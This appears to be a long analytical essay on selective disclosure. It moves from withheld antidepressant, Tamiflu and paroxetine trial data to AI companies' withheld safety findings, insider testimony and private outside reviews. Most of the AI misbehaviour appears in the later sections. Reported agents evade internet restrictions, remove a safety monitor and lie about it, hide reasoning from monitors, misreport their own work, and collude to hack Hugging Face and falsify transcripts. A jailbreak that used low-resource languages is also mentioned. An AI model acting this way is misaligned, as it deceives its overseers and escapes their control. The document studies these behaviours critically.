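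The best evidence of what selection does in practice comes from medicine. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later submit their results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them.

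| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA judged that only 51% had. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective, with an average standardized effect size of 0.41, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat a placebo in the complete data, so selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them.

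Nissen and colleagues use the same trials to estimate r. Only three of the 24 clearly negative trials were published as negative, which is a little over a tenth of the publication rate for positive trials. That ratio is close to the level at which readers in the example above start to become more confident in a false claim.

*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those were included in articles that combined several trials. Only 12% of the combined articles examined whether the drug worked better than a placebo, which the trials were designed to test. A company could therefore truthfully say it had published a trial even though the trial's main result was hard to find.

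Even an article devoted to one negative trial could disguise the result. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 trials of antidepressants, 52 of which the FDA considered negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of the 52. In ten of these, the authors made the trial look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or changing which outcome counted as the main one. Another five had abstracts that made the result sound better than it was. A busy doctor would have recognised only the remaining ten as negative.

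Publication has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had openly reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and journals overstated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10. But there were only 15 negative trials, and of the six that were never published, five tested the same drug, vilazodone.

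The antidepressant studies were about how well the drugs worked, but Study 329 shows that selection can also hide harm. The company now called GlaxoSmithKline ran the trial, which compared the antidepressant paroxetine with an older drug, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 article presented paroxetine as safe and effective for them. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the company's data and concluded that neither drug worked and that both caused more harm than the placebo. MDedge reports that depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, and that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

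For 34% of the participants, the reanalysts also had the original case report forms, the detailed records that doctors kept for each patient. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* explains that these forms let them reclassify some events. Some episodes that the company had listed as "mood lability" were suicidal in the reanalysts' judgment. Readers of the 2001 article could not have discovered this because they had only the misleading label.

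The dispute over Tamiflu, an influenza drug that governments had stockpiled, began with entire trials missing from the published literature. The claim that it prevented serious complications relied heavily on a 2003 article pooling ten trials, eight of which the manufacturer, Roche, had never published in full. In 2014, after obtaining the full study reports, Tom Jefferson and his colleagues at Cochrane concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. A 2015 analysis of individual patients' data, paid for by a foundation with Roche's support, did find fewer admissions among people with confirmed influenza. The full reports did not end the disagreement, but they allowed both sides to argue about the same trials.

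A withheld result can be good news for whoever withheld it. Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, expected withheld results to be unfavorable. They took 41 published estimates, each combining several trials, of how well nine drugs worked, and added unpublished results from the FDA's files. The new data lowered 19 of the estimates, raised 19 and left three unchanged. The typical change was 11% when an estimate fell and 13% when it rose. On four outcomes, a drug that had shown no significant benefit now showed one.

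Hart and colleagues could add unpublished data to only one estimate of harm. The drug looked more harmful afterwards, but one estimate is far too few to generalise from. The results for benefits were mixed, and they came from only nine of the 24 drugs with unpublished outcomes, because the other 15 had no suitable review to update. Still, the mixed results are a good reason not to correct for missing data by reducing every published benefit by a third, the figure for antidepressants. For one antipsychotic, aripiprazole, the added data cut the estimated improvement on one psychiatric scale by 53% and raised it on another by 166%.

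### How the results came out

In each case, someone outside the company had to obtain the data or find it in a regulator's files, usually years after doctors had begun prescribing the drug.

| Results | What brought them out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of 12 antidepressants | The companies' duty to report to the FDA; freedom-of-information requests for eight drugs and the FDA's website for four | About 4 to 20 years from a drug's approval to the 2008 comparison |
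| Tamiflu | A public campaign by the Cochrane reviewers and the *BMJ* | About four years from the first requests in 2009 to the full reports in 2013 |
| Study 329 | A fraud lawsuit by New York's attorney general in 2004; later, researchers' requests for the underlying data | 14 years from the original article to the reanalysis |
| Outcomes added by Hart and colleagues | The FDA's website | About ten years from approval to the reanalysis |

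The New York lawsuit accused GlaxoSmithKline of suppressing and misreporting its trials of paroxetine in children. The company settled within months and agreed to post summaries of its trials online. By 2014 it had to post the results of every trial it sponsored, and *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used the full set to assess the drug in adults. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a hostile account of the affair, says internal documents that came out in litigation show that a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the 2001 article.

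Summaries were not enough to correct the record on Study 329. In 2013, researchers launched an initiative to restore misreported trials and wrote to the companies that had funded the trials, asking them to publish or correct the results. If a company did not, outsiders would try to do so themselves, as Le Noury and colleagues did for Study 329.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. The FDA had already put its reviews online, so nobody was hiding the missing outcomes. But extracting them was slow and difficult, and the published estimates that Hart and colleagues examined went years without them. A developer that scatters its safety results across blog posts and appendices could cause the same problem without withholding anything.

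### Reports of withheld AI findings

No regulator has a list of the studies that AI companies have run, so nobody can calculate r for them as Nissen and colleagues did for antidepressants. The evidence that AI companies publish selectively comes from journalists' reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources, and from a few counts by outsiders.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that showed AI in a bad light, such as findings on the jobs it might replace (summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). The issue reportedly led at least two employees to leave, including Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR. He reportedly wrote in an internal message that the research team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI disputed that description and told WIRED that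 the team's work also covered the disruption AI might cause.

Cunningham's departure is documented, but the claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings is an allegation. Gizmodo's summary does not identify any study that the company blocked, though it mentions one that OpenAI published, which found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. One would expect to see a favourable study like this if the allegation were true, but also if the research had simply found a benefit.

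Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, explained under his own name why he left, writing that the company's high profile made it hard for him to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. This is firmer evidence of restrictions on publishing, though he did not say that OpenAI had suppressed negative results.

In June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, which gives outside researchers access to data on how people use its products, under a non-disclosure agreement. In its request for proposals, OpenAI (2026) also offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. The researchers control the design and analysis of their studies, but must share interim findings with OpenAI and publish through "the agreed OpenAI review path", which is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

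The first three aims are ordinary conditions for using a company's confidential data. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer, and could mean anything from adding a missing caveat to softening an unwelcome conclusion. The request doesn't set a deadline for the review or specify what happens if OpenAI and a researcher disagree. It calls all its terms preliminary, so the signed contracts may cover both points.

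OpenAI could also influence what the public learns without blocking a paper. Each project has to produce at least one piece of writing, but an unpublished memo is enough. In the programme's favour, its suggested questions include which workers AI is displacing and who is failing to benefit from it. OpenAI (2026) also updated its launch statement on 5 August with a link to the researchers it had chosen, a kind of list that few AI companies have given outsiders. In a year or two, outsiders will be able to check how many of these researchers have published and what they found.

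The restrictions reported at Google DeepMind apply to research more generally. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported, citing current and former staff, that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Some staff thought the company was unlikely to publish work showing that its Gemini models were less capable or less safe than rival models. One said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. If the staff member was right, the vetting held back unfavorable findings about a competitor as well as about Google.

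*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. Strauss and colleagues counted papers by leading companies and universities and found signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have been protecting its competitive position, but also that it had turned from pure research towards building Gemini. Either explanation could hold even if the company treated favourable and unfavourable findings alike.

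A study organised by the US government is a better-documented case of a missing report. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which follows a WIRED investigation, says the participants found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. For example, they got Meta's Llama model to give information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

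NIST had a finished report but had not published it when WIRED's story appeared in August 2025. The reasons are only alleged, and NIST and its parent department declined to comment. Several people familiar with the study told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and one participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, which suggests that the change of government was not the only obstacle.

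The figure of 139 is a selected result because it counts only the attacks that worked. Nobody can say how often the safeguards failed without knowing how many attacks the participants tried. The full report might show that the systems were weaker than the figure suggests, or that most attacks did not work.

### Counting what companies test and publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, studied a form of selection that outsiders could partly observe. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Developers use the site's rankings in their publicity, and the site let them test models privately before release. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

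Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer could test versions privately and that it published scores only for models that developers later released. It also objected that the study's simulations treated the versions as equally good. If one version is better, a developer that tests several and releases that one has improved its product. Votes cast after the release should also remove much of the luck from the winning version's score. The reply is less convincing when the ranked version is not the one people can use. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for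 conversation, different from the model the public could download, and LMArena itself said that Meta should have made this clearer.

Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the site. The rankings measure which answers people prefer, so inflated scores would not make a model look safer. But a developer could choose among safety tests in the same way, and no website operator would have a record of the versions it had tried.

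To find gaps in what companies publish on risk, Strauss and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect and argue that companies have little incentive to publicise harm from products they sell.

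The universities' figure was only 6%, though, and the gap varied widely by topic. In the counts below, an institution gets partial credit for a paper it co-wrote with others.

| Topic | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
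| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities did to misinformation and medicine, about the same share to persuasion, and twice the share to their models' mistakes. Hiding unflattering results would not obviously produce this pattern, since inventing facts makes a chatbot look very bad. Companies may study errors more because fixing them improves the product. They also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability overall, compared with 12% for universities.

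The counts are rough because Strauss and colleagues found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and they left out system cards, which contain many of the companies' safety tests. The counts also don't show whether the results were favorable. A company could publish often on persuasion and still leave out the studies in which its own model was most manipulative.

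## What silence and insider testimony can show

Counting papers, as Strauss and colleagues did, can reveal a gap in what companies publish on a topic. Readers can't use such a count to interpret a single missing result, as when a system card reports hacking tests but nothing on biological weapons. They have only indirect evidence from the developer's silence and whatever people inside the company are willing to say.

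### The unravelling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how silence can reveal bad news. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5, can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie about it. Buyers know this and consider each grade equally likely. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Buyers would then expect a 2 from the sellers who remained silent, so those with a 3 would speak up. Buyers would expect 1.5 from the rest, so sellers with a 2 would speak up too. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by speaking, and buyers correctly treat silence as a 1.

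If readers assumed the worst about any missing safety results, AI developers would publish their results without any law requiring it. Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if readers know that the result exists and the developer can show it without expense or other burden.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped the first condition in 1985. Suppose half the sellers never tested their product and cannot prove that they didn't. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent and pass as untested. Buyers expect about 2.6 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 2 no longer has a reason to disclose it. DeepSeek's v3.2 system card didn't mention safety tests, so readers couldn't tell from it whether DeepSeek had run none or had withheld the results.

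Robert Verrecchia had dropped the second condition in 1983. If disclosing results is costly, for instance because rivals learn from them, sellers with decent but unspectacular results also stay silent. AI developers cite costs of this kind, such as misuse and the loss of trade secrets, as reasons for withholding results.

### Putting numbers on silence

Let b be the probability, before anyone notices the silence, that the result is or would be bad. Let q be the chance that the developer ran the test, and h the chance that it would withhold a good result for other reasons. Assume for now that it never shows a bad one. If the truth is bad, readers always meet silence. If the truth is good, they meet silence when the developer ran no test (1 − q) or ran one and withheld the result (qh). Bayes' rule then gives:

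P(bad given silence) = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q + qh))

The table starts from a 20% chance of a bad result.

| Chance that the developer ran the test (q) | Chance that it would withhold a good result (h) | Probability of a bad result, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33% |

The first row shows the unravelling argument. In the second, even a 10% chance that nobody ran the test leaves considerable doubt. The third row is closer to the position of most system card readers, who know that developers withhold many harmless details. Silence should make them a little more worried, but a bad result is still less likely than not.

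Readers can sometimes estimate from a developer's past reporting whether it ran a test and whether it would have published a good score. If a developer reported the same test for its last five models but not for the sixth, both are likely. If it has never reported that kind of test, its silence about the latest model means much less.

Developers sometimes publish bad results, which weakens the inference further, because silence is informative only to the extent that a developer withholds good and bad results at different rates. If the developer in the third row withheld half its bad results as well as half its good ones, the probability of a bad result given silence would stay at 20%.

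"Bad" here means unwelcome to whoever holds the result. For a campaign group trying to catch a model behaving dangerously, a bad result is one where the model behaves well. If readers know that the group tested a model and then published nothing, they should worry a little less about that model.

### How readers respond to silence

People tend to read too little into silence, even when the unravelling argument applies perfectly. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it truthfully or say nothing. The other then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

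In an experiment where some players could report or withhold a number and others had to guess it, players with high numbers mostly reported them, while players with low numbers often kept quiet. The guessers did not lower their guesses enough when a number was withheld, so players with low numbers benefited from keeping quiet. The guessers became more sceptical when the researchers told them the true number after each round. Readers of system cards rarely get that kind of feedback, since most withheld results never become public.

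Alan Mathios found something similar in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s, low-fat salad dressings carried them and most of the fattiest dressings did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers had evidently not realized that an unlabeled dressing was probably high in fat.

These findings don't justify assuming the worst about every missing safety test. In the game, everyone knew that the number existed and that reporting it was free. A reader who interprets a gap in a system card the same way will often infer danger when the developer was only protecting a trade secret or never ran the test.

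### Weighing testimony

An insider can say whether a test took place and roughly how it went. The likelihood ratio of this testimony depends heavily on what the insider could observe. An engineer who read the transcripts is a better source on what a model did than a colleague who heard about them secondhand and can report mainly what people were saying.

The number of witnesses matters less than whether they learned of the claim independently. Suppose each of 24 people is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. If their reports are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 2²⁴, or almost 17 million. If all 24 heard it from the same colleague, their reports add almost nothing to the colleague's own. If there is a 10% chance that a false rumour would have convinced all of them, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however many people a journalist interviews.

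Readers can check a named witness's track record, but for an anonymous witness they have to rely on the journalist's. Companies have track records too. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is a reason to discount later warnings somewhat, though GPT-2 was far weaker than any model now in dispute.

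Testimony is usually more credible when it harms the speaker. American courts allow some second-hand statements as evidence because people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. An employee who talks to a reporter without permission may lose a job or valuable shares, and whistleblower law removes only part of that risk. But a sincere speaker can still be wrong, and it can be hard to tell whether a statement harms the speaker at all. A company that calls its own model dangerous might be admitting a fault or advertising the model's power.

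### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reprints the Journal's article in full. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up too easily.

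OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had shelved the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. But Reuters, in a story on the Journal's report published by CNA as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company "did not immediately respond" to a request for comment. A reader who saw only that line might have thought OpenAI was avoiding the subject, although its head of safety systems had already discussed it on the record.

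Jain's account is good testimony. She gave her name, her job put her in a position to know, and what she said was unflattering to a product that OpenAI had planned to sell. Her account also came a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it has launched new models. But she was OpenAI's only named witness, and the Journal's article names no tests and gives no scores or transcripts. Readers learned that the model did worse than its predecessor, but not how much worse or how far it fell short of the required standard.

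The missing scores are weak evidence that the shortfall was large. Developers write system cards mainly for models they release, so OpenAI would probably have published nothing about a shelved model whether the shortfall was small or large.

Other factors could fully or partly explain the decision. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day. If GPT-6.1 Astra compared badly with rival products, citing safety would have been less embarrassing for OpenAI than admitting the model was weak. However, the Journal describes it as more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, which counts against this explanation. OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to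 hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. This pressure could have made OpenAI stricter even if Jain's account is true.

Marketing is a poor explanation in this case. A company might benefit from rumours that its model is too powerful to release, but few customers want an agent that misreports its own work.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Some readers may also have connected this incident with the decision, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that the agent was a different model. The incident is evidence about OpenAI's containment, but almost none about GPT-6.1 Astra.

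OpenAI could use existing tests to distinguish between these explanations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives users about coding work, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it respects warnings. If OpenAI published both models' scores on those tests, the pass mark, and the date it set that mark, readers could see whether the regression was large enough to explain the decision. A tiny difference would make commercial or legal motives more plausible.

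These scores became more important when OpenAI released the next version. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. According to its summary, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults Jain had described in GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided that it could tolerate it after all. The summary cannot show which, because it compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the previous released model, and not with GPT-6.1.

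### What Pachocki's essay released

Developers sometimes publish internal figures voluntarily. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which included measurements of how well the company's models predict text. He wanted developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, the small unit of text that it processes. Its logarithm is an average over all N tokens in a test text:

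log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the tokens before it)

A lower log-perplexity is better. If Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of about 37% (using the geometric mean across tokens). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the levels at which OpenAI says new abilities appeared. The middle column follows from the formula.

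| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Ability, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities expected, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. The table therefore describes what has already happened and is a weak basis for predicting what a model at 0.69 will do.

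Outsiders cannot recalculate the figures, because the test text is a held-out portion of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. They can still criticize the method. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* summarises the weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do much more. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and says OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

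By publishing the figures, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged. This drawback makes the disclosure more credible, though the essay also served OpenAI's interests by arguing for limits that would bind its rivals. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's coverage mentions any other developer agreeing to the proposal.

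Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish the same measurements. Anthropic almost certainly has them, since developers track them throughout training. But a company that regards such figures as trade secrets would withhold them whether they were good or bad, so Anthropic's silence is very weak evidence of how fast its models are improving.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Two days after the essay, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The most advanced models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story"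 to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These are several claims, and the same sources are not equally good witnesses to all of them.

| Claim | Who could know | Evidence already public | Disclosure that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are debating whether to release or train more models | Anyone who took part | Named researchers and executives calling for a slower pace | An anonymous staff survey with its response rate |
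| Unreleased models are far more capable | Staff who use them | Mathematical proofs; OpenAI's perplexity figures | Scores for released and unreleased models on the same tests |
| Internal models hide or fake their reasoning | Staff who ran the tests or read the transcripts | Related findings about released models | Transcripts, prompts and the number of runs |
| The companies cannot release them safely | Nobody directly, since it is a judgement | The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The safety bar and the results measured against it |

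Two dozen people are strong evidence for the first claim, because each could have witnessed the debate, but much weaker evidence for the third. Perhaps only a few of them had seen a model write a false explanation, and the rest had heard about it. Mills gives no figure for how often models did this.

In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence for the claims, because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products whether a report about them is right or wrong.

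OpenAI's own published findings make the third claim more plausible. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Both findings concern released models. Stronger internal models may well do the same more often, but a model that can evade a monitor in a test may not do so in ordinary use.

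Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) dismissed the story as "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Talk of models far beyond anything on sale could help companies raise money or sell restricted access, and Anthropic had recently listed its shares. Marketing therefore explains the claims about capability fairly well, but it doesn't explain why some employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time that day, but this is very weak evidence against the marketing explanation because many things can move a share price in a morning.

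More plausibly, the sources were sincere but unrepresentative. Employees who want to halt training have a reason to talk to a reporter and describe the worst behaviour they know of, while colleagues who think the problems are manageable have less reason to call. The two companies employ thousands of people, so two dozen could all be telling the truth and still hold a minority view. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had said under his own name in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. His statement shows that at least one senior employee shares the concern, but not how many other senior staff do.

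A staff survey could show how common the view is, but only transcripts and test results could show whether it is right. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the article by saying the public should hear from the employees directly. Public questioning would at least establish how many of them had read the transcripts and how many were repeating what a colleague had told them.

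## Outside reviewers with private access

Transcripts and test results could settle much of what the Axios sources alleged, but developers rarely publish them in full. Under private access, a developer lets named outsiders see unpublished evidence on agreed terms, and the outsiders then report what they can. Their second opinion is useful to the public only if they saw enough evidence and were free to disagree with the developer.

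### How a private review works

The developer normally chooses the reviewer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that experts have questioned reviewers' independence for that reason. The two sides then agree on the questions, the period to cover and the time allowed, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer supplies documents, transcripts or a model, sometimes only on its own premises. Some reviewers can only read what they are given, while others can run tests. In June, for example, METR (2026) evaluated the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning.

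Before the reviewer publishes anything, the developer checks the draft for secrets. The contract determines how much power this gives the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer with that right can block an unwelcome conclusion. The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none of them had editorial control or a right to approve the public report. Under those terms, a developer can hide the support for a conclusion but can't block the conclusion itself.

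Journal review and air accident investigation divide these powers differently.

| | Private review | Journal review | Air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The developer | The journal's editor | A public agency |
| Who sets the questions | The developer and the reviewer, by agreement | The reviewers | The agency |
| What the reviewers see | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The manuscript and whatever the authors attach | Wreckage, recordings and records, by legal order if necessary |
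| Who controls the published text | The reviewer, subject to the developer's redactions or approval | The authors, subject to the editor's decision | The agency |

A private reviewer can see far more than a journal referee, unless the journal or conference has something like the confidential panel proposed for NeurIPS. But the referee answers to an editor who has no stake in the result.

Accident investigators have both access and independence. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board asks airlines and manufacturers for technical experts, but it writes the findings itself and can subpoena evidence. It also withholds some material, such as cockpit audio, which it releases only as a transcript. An investigator can therefore withhold evidence and still be independent, as long as the company under investigation doesn't decide what to withhold.

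### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

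On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or eventual release?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the agents' key actions, in order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
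7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. The answer to the seventh, which OpenAI requested, was partly yes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be beaten in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

Everything else was outside the investigators' scope. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

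OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The end date makes sense because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either of these, though both bear on whether the company should have seen the attack coming or stopped it sooner.

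The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not put the model back in the same situation and change one thing at a time, as Palisade and Google DeepMind had done in their dispute over shutdown. They could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but could not test those reasons by experiment.

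### How the findings changed with the data

The investigators' data grew on each visit, and so did what they could conclude.

| Visit | Data | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; 150,000 message-board entries, then 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | What kinds of message the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
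| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the same entries | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

(Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Once reassembled, they came to more than 70,000 messages and files.)

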